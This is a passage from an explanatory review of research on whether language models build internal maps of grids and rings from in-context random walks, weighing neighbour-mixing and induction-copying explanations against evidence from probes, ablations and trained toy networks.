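B has two neighbours, A and C, so it receives half of each. A has only one neighbour and receives all of B.

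Before mixing, the squared distance between any two places is 2. Afterwards it depends on where they are on the path:

| Pair | Steps apart | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| A and D | 3 | 2 | 4 |

By symmetry, the squared distance is 0.5 between C and D and 2.5 between B and D. If each connection counts once, the Dirichlet energy falls from 6 to 2. The squared distances between all six pairs add up to 12 before and 11 after, so a uniform shrinking of the vectors does not explain the fall in energy.

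A and D have moved apart even though nothing calculated their positions. Each place received information only from its immediate neighbours. The pairs at the ends are closer together than the pair in the middle, much like the squeezed edges of Llama's grid.

Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The PCA picture changed from a shapeless cloud to a clear 4 by 4 grid after one round of mixing. Llama's individual hidden states were also consistent with the idea. When "math" came after "plane", its hidden state tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for "plane". When "math" came after "egg", its hidden state lay nearer to the average for "egg".

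We should expect a grid-shaped picture and falling energy from any model that mixes each word with the one before it, so on their own they are not evidence that a model has worked out a layout.

The explanation should also apply to Park and colleagues' ring, which Arditi didn't test. In text made of random pairs, the first word of each pair follows an unrelated word. Over many pairs, those unrelated words should average out to nearly the same vector for every place, leaving the neighbours to determine the shape.

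#### Why does the grid take so long to appear?

Arditi concedes several limits to this explanation. The toy version mixes once and adds the previous word's vector unchanged, whereas a real model has many heads and layers, and each head compresses the vector before adding it. That compression could alter the information a great deal. Previous-token heads also work from the first few words, yet the grid becomes clear only late in the text. Arditi studied a single task that copying can solve, and notes that Lepori and colleagues (2026) found these representations largely inert when a task required more than copying.

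In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a fuller theory that may explain the delay. They treat each layer as a round of averaging between places and examine what remains after many rounds. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study.

The four-place path is again enough to show the idea. Give each place a number, and in each round replace it with half its own value plus half the average of its neighbours' values. Three starting patterns behave very differently:

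| Values at A, B, C, D | Size after one round | Size after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | 75% | 42% |
| 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 25% | 2% |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0% | 0% |

Patterns that differ sharply between neighbours vanish almost at once, while the pattern that changes steadily along the path lasts longest. A word's hidden state starts as a mixture of many patterns, mostly related to its ordinary meaning. After several rounds, what remains mostly reflects the word's place on the path. This could explain why "apple" and "orange" started close together and ended up on opposite sides of the ring.

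The averaging also needs enough text. Early on, a place may have been reached from only one of its neighbours, so its average leaves out the others. In the theory, the upper bound on the gap between a word's hidden state and its final form is inversely proportional to the square root of the text's length, so halving the bound takes four times as many words.

On this account, energy falls because of averaging, not because the model is searching for a low-energy arrangement. Yang and colleagues point out that the model could easily reach zero energy by making all the states identical, yet it never does. They found that total energy fell from layer to layer in Llama-3.1-8B while the energy in the smoothest patterns rose.

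Park and colleagues attributed the squeezed edges to the walk visiting outer places less often. Yang and colleagues instead argue that the averaging gives more weight to well-connected places, so the hidden states reflect a slightly different graph from the one the walk used.

The theory assumes that each word attends to earlier copies of itself, to its neighbours, to words in general or to the first token, and doesn't explain how this pattern arises. Yang and colleagues report that these four types account for more than 70% of the attention connections in the real model. That leaves a fair amount unexplained, but the theory does make the late appearance of the grid much less of a problem for Arditi.

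Another test made the walk jump to a random word 1% of the time. With a long enough text, the model's predictions followed the true graph every time. The model could have worked out the layout and corrected the mistakes, but a circuit that counts successors would produce the same result, because a rare jump adds little to the counts compared with steps the walk has taken dozens of times.

### Does the model use the grid at all?

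If the grid were only a side effect, changing it should leave the predictions alone. Two experiments found otherwise.

Park and colleagues tried to "move" the last word to another place by changing its hidden state. They adjusted its first two or three principal components to match those of the target place and left everything else as it was. They then checked how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target:

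| | No change | Random change | Two components | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Square grid | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Hexagonal grid | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

They call this a preliminary test and conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) reproduced the original grid and found similar pictures for several new topologies. Ransome then tried removing the grid instead of editing it. To do this, Ransome combined the main components from ten runs with the same words in the same places, and took the three directions that accounted for 93.3% of their variation. Removing these directions lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

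Ransome then combined this with Arditi's ablations. Without the top 32 previous-token heads, accuracy was 28%, and also removing the three directions lowered it to 20% (chance is 18.8%). Ransome concludes that these heads account for most of the model's accuracy and that the grid is a significant part of how they contribute to it.

Both experiments show that the model uses these directions, but not that it uses them as a map, because directions that separate 16 places on the grid also separate 16 words. If an edit moves "apple" to where "sand" is in the picture, the edited state looks more like "sand", and an induction circuit might simply recall what followed "sand". Removing the directions could make words harder to tell apart, so that the circuit recalls the wrong next words.

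The random directions don't control for this, since three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost no information. A better control would remove three directions that separate the 16 words equally well but don't match the shape of the grid.

Another of Ransome's results favours neighbour mixing. When Ransome rearranged the same words on the grid, the model stored the picture in almost entirely different directions. With neighbour mixing, the directions come from the words themselves, so they should change whenever the words get new neighbours. A general-purpose map might be expected to keep a fixed direction for, say, position from one side of the grid to the other, whichever words were there.

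### Two graphs in the same text

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B both copies pairs and infers structure. They mixed walks from a 16-place grid and a 16-place ring, switching between them every 100 tokens.

#### Separate pictures

In one version, the grid and the ring used the same 16 words. When half the text came from each graph, Kowalyshyn and colleagues could recover both layouts from the hidden states, in sets of directions at right angles to each other. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two layouts.

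However, a blend might look the same as this. With neighbour mixing, each word's average state would contain traces of both its grid neighbours and its ring neighbours. If the two layouts are unrelated, PCA could easily pick out one in some components and the other in the rest. Those components would be at right angles whatever the model was doing, because PCA components always are. The researchers judged the layouts from plots, and they list as a next step directly measuring the angles between the model's directions and the two graphs' own patterns.

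Their energy measurements don't support the claim of a growing internal layout either. They divided the energy by the overall spread of the hidden states, giving well-connected places more weight, so lower values mean that neighbouring places have more similar hidden states. A growing layout would lower this value, but it rose slightly, from 0.785 with a short text to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, a change well within the stated uncertainty of 0.076. Sixteen unrelated vectors would score about 1.07 on either graph, so neighbours were somewhat alike at both points, but they didn't become more alike as the text grew. Kowalyshyn and colleagues nevertheless write that the geometry and the behaviour "move together".

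Normalised energy may be a poor guide to how a model uses a layout. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that worked examples made models' predictions depend more on the graph information in their hidden states but barely changed normalised energy.

#### Which graph did the model learn faster?

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also fitted a formula that treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, "this is a grid" and "this is a ring". The fit suggested that the model needed more evidence for the grid, which takes 96 bits to describe, than for the ring, which takes 64. They see this as a preference for simpler structures and think copying can't explain it.

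But the grid also has 24 connections and the ring has 16, so a copying circuit would have more pairs to learn on the grid. With only two graphs, we can't tell whether the result reflects a preference for simplicity or some other difference between them. The researchers also note that when the two graphs used the same words, one fitted value reached the limit of its allowed range, which may have distorted the comparison.

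#### Patching in connections the text never showed

Their strongest argument comes from a patching experiment. They prepared 200 pairs of texts, with one text from each graph and both ending on the same word. They then patched the hidden state at the last word of the first text into a run on the second. The result is scored 0 if the model still favours neighbours on the second graph as much as it did without the patch, and 1 if it favours neighbours on the first graph as much as it did when run on the first text.

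They also looked separately at "held-out" neighbours, whose connection to the last word did not appear in the second text. A positive figure here means that the patched model favoured these neighbours:

| Layer patched | Preference transferred | Held-out neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

Kowalyshyn and colleagues take the last column as a sign that the effect goes beyond replaying pairs from the text. But the held-out connections are missing only from the text that received the patch. The patch comes from a run on the other text, where the model had read 1,400 tokens of a walk over a graph with at most 24 connections, so it would have seen each connection nearly 60 times on average. An induction circuit could have retrieved those neighbours in that run, and the patch would then transfer the result.

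We learn especially little from the result at layer 30, because the model has only 32 layers. By that point the hidden state is nearly the prediction, so copying it means copying the answer. A proper test would use connections that appear in neither text.

#### Steering from ring to grid

To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state on ring texts from the average on grid texts and added the result at the last word of new ring texts. At five times its natural size, this vector moved the model 0.449 of the way from favouring ring neighbours to favouring grid neighbours. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. A random vector of the same length moved the model 0.019 of the way, and a vector computed from shuffled labels moved it −0.006.

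These controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation for the effect. The model seems to have some signal for which kind of graph it is reading about, which a plain table of word pairs wouldn't require. But at its natural size, the vector moved the preference by only 0.087.

The score also compares two groups of words, so it would rise even if the vector made ring neighbours less likely without making grid neighbours more likely. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that held-out neighbours remained much harder to shift by steering. This is roughly what we would expect if the signal influences which remembered pairs the model relies on but can't supply pairs the model never read.

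### Predicting a pair of words that never appeared

An induction circuit that matches exact words can't reproduce a pair that hasn't appeared earlier in the text. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) used this limitation to test Gemma 2 27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*.

Hosseini and colleagues' first experiment used an ordinary 6 by 6 grid. The model read a long random walk followed by a five-word walk, and it scored valid next words higher than invalid ones. It did almost equally well whether or not the same five-word sequence had appeared earlier in the text. The researchers conclude that the model wasn't relying only on copying. The result rules out copying of whole sequences, but an induction circuit needs only pairs of consecutive words, and the long walk could supply those even when the five-word sequence was new.

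The second, more demanding experiment used a hidden 4 by 4 grid with four words for each place. Whenever the walk reached a place, the text showed one of its four words at random. For example, one place might have "dog", "cat", "horse" and "sheep", and a neighboring place "bread", "rice", "cheese" and "soup". The text could then contain "dog rice", "cat bread" and "horse soup".

They then removed certain pairs from the text, such as every "dog bread", while leaving other pairs that connected the same two places. After about 2,000 tokens, they tested the model on the missing pairs. It still gave neighbouring places higher scores than other places. This advantage was 2.2 standard deviations larger than after a short text, but 0.78 smaller than for pairs that the model had read.

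This is better evidence against simple pair copying than anything in the patching experiments. If the model had stored only a list of exact pairs, "dog bread" should have had no support. But the result is weaker because the researchers added up the scores for the words at neighbouring places without making clear whether they left out pairs that had appeared, such as "dog rice". If they included those pairs, copying could have contributed to the total.

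A model could also predict the missing pair without a grid. Hosseini and colleagues deliberately gave each place four words with similar meanings. A model that represents "dog" and "cat" as similar could use what followed "cat" to predict "bread" after "dog". That would be induction between kinds of word instead of exact words. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, had already asked whether the basic induction mechanism could handle such hierarchical structure.

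Giving each place four unrelated words, such as "dog", "hammer", "Tuesday" and "cloud", would block this shortcut. The model would then have to work out from the walk alone which words belonged together. Hosseini and colleagues made no causal interventions, so their experiment also can't show which part of the model produced the predictions. They found that the model's hidden states followed a straighter path from word to word as the text grew longer, but they report only that this correlated with better predictions.

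Even with unrelated words, the test would be more about how words are grouped than about the shape of the grid, because the walk had crossed between the two places many times using other pairs. A harder test would leave out one connection completely, so that the walk visits both places and everything around them but never steps directly from one to the other. Counting successors would give a model no reason to expect that step, but recognising the layout as a square grid would.

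## Can a model use a layout it has picked up from a walk?

A model can continue a walk by recalling which words followed the current one, so continuing it correctly doesn't show that the model has worked out the layout. A stricter test follows the walk with a different task that depends on the same layout. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) ran tests like this on four open and four commercial models. They concluded that models often represent a layout without being able to use it.

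A representation is deployable in a given context if it affects the model's response there, and inert if it doesn't. It is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts unlike the one that produced it. A layout could therefore help a model continue a walk and still be inert when the model answers a question about that walk.

The open models were Google's Gemma 3, in sizes of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2, with 13 billion. The researchers gave them random walks on 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 grids, or randomly chosen pairs of neighbours from lines of 16 and 25 places. Besides Dirichlet energy, they measured distance correlation, which is high when words many steps apart in the layout have hidden states that are far apart.

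As in Park and colleagues' experiments, the hidden states generally came to match the layout as the text grew longer. But OLMo 2 picked up the 16-place line quickly and then lost it later in the text. To test each model when its layout was clearest, Lepori and colleagues chose the text length with the highest distance correlation for each model and layout.

### A short interruption

The first experiment presented the next-word task in two ways. In one, the walk was the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens came between the walk's last word and the model's prediction. The open models reliably named a valid next word in the first version but struggled in the second.

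The layouts scored about equally well on both measures in the two versions, and any small difference favoured the version in which the models did badly. A poorer layout therefore doesn't explain the difference in performance. Longer texts didn't solve the problem.

Lepori and colleagues take this as evidence that the models mostly didn't use the layout. The result also fits the models copying pairs with an induction circuit. When the walk continues uninterrupted, the current word is the walker's position, so the model can look up which words followed it earlier. After the interruption, the current token is a formatting marker, so the model must first retrieve the last word of the walk and then look up what followed that word. This extra step would explain why the models did well only without the interruption, even though the layout was present both times.

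### Applying a rule to a new word

In the second experiment, the prompt contained the walk followed by examples of a rule that links words by position, such as "the word two cells down". The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The prompt never stated the rule, because a walk without directions doesn't determine which way is down.

Matsutani and colleagues, who later adapted the task, print a prompt that shows what it involves. The walk visits 48 places on a 4 by 4 grid of fruits, among which they count the cucumber. Six examples follow:

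- peach → apple
- citrus → strawberry
- lemon → cherry
- lime → fig
- berry → banana
- prune → tomato

The model must complete "pear → ?". It never sees the grid, but the walk and the examples fit this one:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| peach | citrus | apple | strawberry |
| lemon | lime | cherry | fig |
| pear | berry | cucumber | banana |
| prune | plum | tomato | (not visited) |

Each example moves two places to the right, so the answer is "cucumber". Turning the grid on its side would make this the "two down" rule.

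The walk never steps between "pear" and "berry". "Pear" appears only once, between two mentions of "lemon", so a model can't find the neighbour to the right of "pear" by recalling pairs. It has to work out that neighbour from the rest of the grid. The example "lemon → cherry" puts "lemon" next to "lime", at the left edge. "Peach" is above "lemon", so "pear" must be below "lemon", next to "berry".

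A model could also guess well without any layout. On a 4 by 4 grid, only eight words have another word two places to their right, and no word is both an input and an output of the rule. The six examples use 12 words and the question one more, which leaves three of the 16 unused. A model that picked at random from these three would be right a third of the time. In this prompt, one of the three never appears in the text, so the choice is between "cucumber" and "plum".

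#### How good is 40%?

Lepori and colleagues tested "one down" and "two down" on every layout, and "two down and one across" on the larger grid. They gave ten examples in most cases, but six for "two down" on the 4 by 4 grid. The open models did poorly throughout. They did best on the 4 by 4 grid, scoring about 40% on both "one down" and "two down".

For one-step rules, a model could pick one of the word's neighbours at random. On the 16-place line, 15 words have a word after them. The first of these has only one neighbour, so the guess is always right, and the other 14 have two:

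(1 + 14 × ½) / 15 = 53.3%

The same method gives these baselines:

| Layout | Accuracy from guessing a neighbour |
|---|---|
| 16-place line | 53.3% |
| 25-place line | 52.1% |
| 4 by 4 grid | 33.3% |
| 5 by 5 grid | 31.2% |

A score of 40% on the 4 by 4 grid is therefore only a little better than guessing under the one-step rule, or than the one third a model could score under the two-step rule by avoiding used words. These scores are weak evidence that the open models used the layout at all.

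### Was the problem the rule or the layout?

A model could fail this task because it couldn't learn the rule from the examples, or because it couldn't use the layout from the walk. To tell these apart, Lepori and colleagues kept the examples but replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models passed 75% on the 4 by 4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules. Those models could learn the rule when they had the coordinates, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain their failures after a walk.

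The researchers then looked for the layout in the hidden states of the words in the examples. Normalised Dirichlet energy was higher there than for the same words in the walk, so the layout was less clear where the models needed it to work out the rule. They conclude that the models did not carry the layout over to the new task.

Both results may also have occurred because the models never had a layout good enough for the rule. With the coordinate list, a model can follow "two down" by adding 2 to a number and looking up the result. A walk gives no coordinates, and the grid in the hidden states may come from the model mixing each word with the one before it. This mixing would also explain why the grid was fainter in the examples, where words no longer follow their neighbours on the grid.

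The two measures can't settle this because they use only distances. The rule also requires direction, since the words two places down and two places across are equally far away. Exact distances would also determine the directions, except that the whole grid could still be rotated or flipped. Approximate distances might not, so the model could represent which words were nearby but not which of them was two places down.

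Lepori and colleagues define an inert representation as one with no causal role, but they infer the absence of that role from wrong answers and from the geometry. They didn't edit the layout to see whether the answers changed. A model that used its layout badly would also give wrong answers, so "inert" may be too strong for some of these cases.

### Reasoning models

The third experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 on the rule task. These are reasoning models, so they could write out every word's neighbours, start from one of the four corner words, which have only two neighbours each, and fill in the rest of the grid. The walks were 1,500 tokens long, so each connection appeared many times.

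Many of these models did much better than the open ones, and some did fairly well on lines with the one-step and two-step rules, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models' reasoning was limited to 5,000 tokens, though early tests suggested that this made little difference. GPT-5 had no such limit.

The right answer is also easier to guess on a line. If a model picked at random among the words exactly two steps away, it would get the two-step rule right 57% of the time on the 16-place line and 25% of the time on the 4 by 4 grid. Some of the gap between lines and grids may therefore come from lines having fewer plausible answers, rather than from the model having a better map of the line.

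When the text listed the coordinates, both Gemini models scored at or near 100%, so they had no trouble learning the rule. Lepori and colleagues also asked them to describe the structure behind 1,000 walks on grids. Another run of Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the descriptions, and it marked one as correct if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put every word in the wrong place. The models did well but not perfectly on this lenient test. They could often recognise that the walk came from a 4 by 4 grid and still fail to say which word was two places below another.

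Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples linked positions on it, raised their scores, but the models still made mistakes. This suggests that the difficulty came from both recognising the grid and placing the words on it.

#### What happened without the reasoning?

If written reasoning made up for a layout the model had picked up but couldn't use, removing that reasoning should have lowered accuracy. Cutting Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to 128 tokens, the lowest the researchers could set, generally did lower its accuracy on both the rule task and the next-word task. They could switch off Flash's reasoning completely, and the results were mixed. Flash sometimes did much better without it, especially when naming a valid next word on a line.

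Lepori and colleagues speculate that when Flash answered without written reasoning, which was sometimes faulty, it used a layout in its hidden states. But naming a neighbour on a line requires recalling only one adjacent pair. Flash may have recalled that pair correctly when it answered at once and introduced errors when it reasoned at length.

### Did the models know that the walk mattered?

A model might have a usable layout but fail to connect the examples to the walk. Lepori and colleagues tried to make the connection clear by giving an open model three rounds of a 500-word walk followed by three examples, all with the same rule and the same grid of words. The model still did poorly. Longer walks didn't help Gemma 3 27B either.

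Matsutani and colleagues got a different result in September 2026. Before the final question, they showed models up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, examples and answer. The words were in different places every time, so a model couldn't copy an answer from one demonstration to the next. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested, including Qwen3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. It also rose when the demonstrations used different topologies from the final question.

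GPT-6.1-Terra did best, scoring above 80% with 32 demonstrations. It ran with reasoning turned off and a 16-token limit on its reply, so it had no room to write out the grid.

Much of the improvement in smaller models came from ruling out words that the examples had already used. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which destroys most of the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. The three closed models did clearly worse, so they were using the walk's order. When models chose one of the three remaining words, their accuracy also rose above the 33% expected from guessing, most of all in the closed models.

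This is good evidence that some newer models can use a layout from a walk for a new task when they have seen how the task works. It doesn't update the results for reasoning models, because Matsutani and colleagues turned reasoning off in two of the three closed models and set it to "low" in the third, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

#### What changed inside the models?

Demonstrations didn't make the layout any easier for a probe to find. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, the probe's score for telling pairs of neighbours from other pairs was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

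Adding demonstrations changed where the model stored the layout. In the last layer, a probe fitted to states without demonstrations scored 0.66 on states with 16 demonstrations, while a probe fitted to the latter scored 0.74. The words in the examples also reflected the layout more closely as the number of demonstrations grew, whereas Lepori and colleagues had found a weakening.

To test whether the models were using the layout, Matsutani and colleagues removed the directions that their probes relied on, fitted new probes and repeated the process. They compared this with removing random directions. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the 4 by 4 grid, given as the fall in the log-probability of the right answer:

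| Directions removed | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random | 0.221 | 0.052 |

Removing the layout did about twice as much damage as removing random directions when the model was given demonstrations, and about half as much when it wasn't. Demonstrations increased this relative damage in all 15 combinations of Qwen3 model and layout, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations lead models to use the layout more, though still only partially.

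But the damage from removing the layout hardly changed in this example. The comparison shifted because removing random directions became less harmful. Across all 15 combinations, removing the layout did more damage with demonstrations in eight and less in seven. Using random removal as a baseline is a reasonable way to account for a model being more fragile under some prompts than others, but the conclusion depends heavily on it. The effect was also small, since a fall of 0.106 lowers the probability of the right answer by only about 10%.

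### Would a larger model do better?

Lepori and colleagues tested open models with at most 27 billion parameters and commercial models from 2025. But size alone may not remove the difficulty. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning off and tested 15 open models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters. The prompt listed every connection in a random graph of 50 to 60 nodes, so the models didn't have to infer any links from a walk.

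Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly named a neighbour of a given node 99% to 100% of the time. When asked for a node exactly two steps away, they were right 9% to 40% of the time. A random pick would be right about 14% of the time, given an average of three neighbours per node.

These models could follow links when the prompt stated a chain of facts, such as who directed a film and when that person was born. They combined two such facts correctly every time. Each fact in a chain leads to only one next fact, whereas in the graph the model has to follow several branches and then exclude any node that is also a direct neighbour.

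The two-step rule on a grid branches in the same way, with up to six words exactly two steps away on a 4 by 4 grid and up to eight on a 5 by 5 grid. Some of the failures after a walk may therefore come from the difficulty of searching a branching graph without writing anything down, rather than from a special problem with layouts learned from walks.

### Why might a layout be hard to use?

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe a limit that could leave a model unable to use a layout it has picked up. Information in a transformer flows from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. If the model works out something about a word in layer 20, later tokens can use the result only in their own layers from about 20 onwards.

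In one example, a man takes the day off, picks up his fishing pole and drives to the bank. A model may settle on "river bank" only in its deeper layers. When the next question asks about a cash machine, the early layers have already linked "bank" with money, so the model may say that the bank probably has one.

A grid that forms in late layers could cause the same problem, because the model may have too few layers left to work out the rule and apply it. Written reasoning avoids this limit because the model processes its own words again, starting from the first layer. Lepori and colleagues likewise suggest that making the layout available to earlier layers might help.

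This explanation has not been tested for layouts, and Matsutani and colleagues' probes are partial evidence against it. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the probe already scored 0.70 at layer 4. Some information about neighbours was therefore available early, although it may have been too imprecise for applying the rule.

The models may also use information that these measures miss. The straighter path that Hosseini and colleagues saw in Gemma 2 27B's hidden states went with better predictions on walks, but not with success on tasks learned from a few question-and-answer pairs. A model can evidently learn from its prompt without this straightening. So even if a visible grid plays no part in an answer, the model could still be using a layout that is harder to detect.

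Editing the layout would be a more direct test, as in the steering experiments with "left" and "right". If a model applies the two-step rule to an internal grid, moving "pear" up one row in its hidden states should change the answer from "cucumber" to "cherry".

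## Which kinds of training produce a map?

Small networks let researchers choose every training example, change one kind of data and see whether a map still forms, which is hard to do with a commercial chatbot. In some of these experiments, every training text describes a new layout, so the network must learn to work out layouts as it reads, as a chatbot must when a user describes a room. In others, all the texts describe one place, as with Vafa and colleagues' taxi routes in Manhattan, and the network can store that place in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

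### Random walks against shortest paths

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, gave their networks a new layout every time. They used the design of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and a million 4 by 4 grids. Each grid had fresh two-letter names, so memorising names was no use. A walk looked like this:

ab EAST cd SOUTH ef NORTH cd …

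They trained three models:

- **The walk model** read random walks of 120 steps and learned to predict the next direction and place.
- **The path model** read a walk that visited all 16 places once, then wrote a shortest path between two of them.
- **The mixed model** began as a copy of the path model. It then had further training on shortest paths, but after random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

On 5 by 5 grids, a size not in its training data, the walk model predicted the next step with 98.3% accuracy. The path model scored 100% on its own task but 0% when the walk had a different length. On 5 by 5 grids, it found only 3.6% of paths from one edge to the opposite edge. These paths need four steps in the same direction, which is impossible on a 4 by 4 grid. The mixed model found 78% of them, but averaged 42% across all paths on 5 by 5 grids and 17% on 6 by 6 grids.

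These scores don't rank the models fairly. The walk model had to produce only one valid step, while the other two had to produce a whole path without a mistake. The path model was also trained on walks of only one length, so a different length could have caused errors even if it had a good map.

#### The dip at 11 steps

The walk model's accuracy was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% at about 11 steps, and rose above 96% after 30. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that early in a walk the model used a simple rule, undoing the last move, and that it switched to a map once it had read enough. Undoing the last move is always valid and leads to a place the text has already named.

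The model's preference for undoing moves faded as the walk grew longer, but even at its strongest it was only 0.114 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by about 1.12. A preference this small can still decide every answer if only the model's top choice counts.

The dip may also have a simpler cause. After 11 steps, it is often still unclear where the edges of the grid are, so the model can't determine whether it is possible to go further east. By 30 steps, the evidence is usually better. A model that tracked only its position and the furthest it had gone in each direction would improve in the same way.

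### What does erasing the directions show?

A linear probe predicted each place's coordinates from the walk model's hidden states with an R² of 0.15 in layer 1 and 0.93 in layer 8. On a grid four places wide, an R² of 0.93 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3 of a step. This is much more precise than anything An and colleagues found in Qwen or Llama, although their puzzles were harder.

Baumgartner and colleagues then tested whether the model still needed the moves once it had these coordinates. They used loops such as this one, where the answer is "aa":

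aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST → ?

Researchers set the hidden states at NORTH, WEST and SOUTH to zero at the input to a chosen layer, leaving the place names and the final EAST alone. From that layer on, attention could no longer read the earlier moves. A model could still answer if it had already copied the result into the hidden states of other words, but it would fail if it was still adding up the moves.

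On loops of 4 to 12 steps, the walk model scored close to 0% when the researchers erased the directions in early layers, and 100% when they erased them at layer 8 or later. On two-step loops, which only require undoing a move, accuracy recovered fully by layer 2. The answer to every loop question was the first place named, but the failures in early layers show that the model wasn't just repeating that name, since it wouldn't have needed the directions to do so.

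The path and mixed models improved only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, and they depended on the directions in all 12 layers. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep recomputing their position from the moves, while the walk model consolidates it.

#### Is a stored position a stored layout?

The test shows that by layer 8 the walk model had the information it needed somewhere other than in the earlier direction words, but it doesn't show what that information was. Each place name might hold its own coordinates, which together would make a layout. Or the last word might already hold the answer, "aa", in which case erasing anything else would make no difference.

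Other results suggest that the model represents a layout. The hidden states at the place names formed a grid in layer 7 when the researchers plotted them. The model also named the next place correctly every time it was given a direction, though this presumably covers only places that the walk had already visited. Some of those steps must have completed loops that ended at places other than the start, so the model needed some record of which name belonged to which position.

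The path model's dependence on directions does not prove that it had no map. A map can be a graph whose links carry directions, and the natural place to store "cd is east of ab" is the hidden state of the word EAST between them. Erasing that hidden state would then remove part of the map. The path model may also have needed the directions for longer because it had to write directions in its answer.

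The experiment does not show which part of the training made the difference. The researchers trained the path and mixed models only on the paths the models wrote, never on predicting the walks the models read. A model trained from the start to write shortest paths after random walks would help separate the effect of the walks from the effect of the task. The mixed model is the closest to this, but it had learned its method before it saw a random walk.

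### The same contrast in Manhattan

*World Modeling in Transformers* compared three networks trained on taxi routes, two of them the same size. For one measure, the researchers changed a network's hidden states to represent the taxi at a different intersection, then checked whether the network's next turn was correct for the new location.

| Training routes | Intersections that could be decoded | Intersections where the edit worked | Streets recovered by a probe |
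|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, slightly varied (large network) | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% |
| Random walks (large network) | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

The researchers counted an intersection as decodable if they could identify it at least 90% of the time, and they required the edit to succeed in more than half of the test cases. The map therefore affected the random-walk network's answers.

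The two shortest-route networks had instead learned a "goal compass", the direction to the destination, but mostly not the taxi's location. When the researchers changed this compass, the taxi followed the new direction to within about 25 degrees.

That difference makes sense, because on a shortest route the network can predict much about the next turn from the direction of the destination. On a random walk, any possible turn can come next, so the network can improve its predictions mainly by learning which turns each intersection allows.

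The terms "exploratory" and "goal-directed" are slightly misleading, because the random taxi rides also had a stated destination. They differed from the other rides in being more varied.

The random-walk network also passed a version of the erasure test. Erasing its past positions made its estimate of its current position worse, but erasing its past moves didn't, so it was updating a running estimate. That estimate could fail in unfamiliar conditions. Training rides began nine moves from their destination, while the routes in one test were typically 32 moves long, and on some of them the network confused one intersection with another. Strengthening the correct position in its hidden states raised its success rate on routes with forced detours from 63% to 72%.

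### Position as an average of moves

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) shows that transformers with only one or two layers can track position. The models read up to eight moves of a 20-step walk, without any place names, and predicted the next move. In one version, the walker had to end where it began. In another, it had to end at one of two places, and in a third it had to return home around blocked squares.

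The best prediction depends on both the walker's position and the number of steps remaining. For a walker two squares to the right of home, the chance of going left is 31% with 18 steps remaining and 34% with 12.

The first attention layer found the position by averaging the moves. It represented left and right as opposite vectors, and did the same for up and down. After right, right, up and left, the moves add up to (1, 1), so their average is (0.25, 0.25). The layer also recorded how many moves it had read, which is enough to convert the average into a position.

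Across 36 transformers, a probe tested on new positions recovered this information just after the first attention layer, with an R² of 0.84 to 0.99. The arrangement was also nearly the same whatever the walker's task. Most pairs of versions scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and size. Later processing adapted the shared coordinates to each task, and the similarity fell.

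Because of the blocked squares, the walker could only go up or down, with equal probability, at three different positions. The network didn't need to distinguish these positions to predict the next move, but its hidden states still did. This may not mean that it learned a map beyond what the task required, because the averaging produces a position for every walk, and discarding that position would take extra computation.

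The study also trained 60 recurrent networks (LSTMs and a similar type). They generally predicted about as well, and probes could recover the position, but it was mixed with much more other information. Good predictions therefore don't require a clean set of coordinates. The study didn't test longer walks or new obstacles, and its networks tracked a position but had no named places to arrange around it.

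### Can a network memorise connections without a map?

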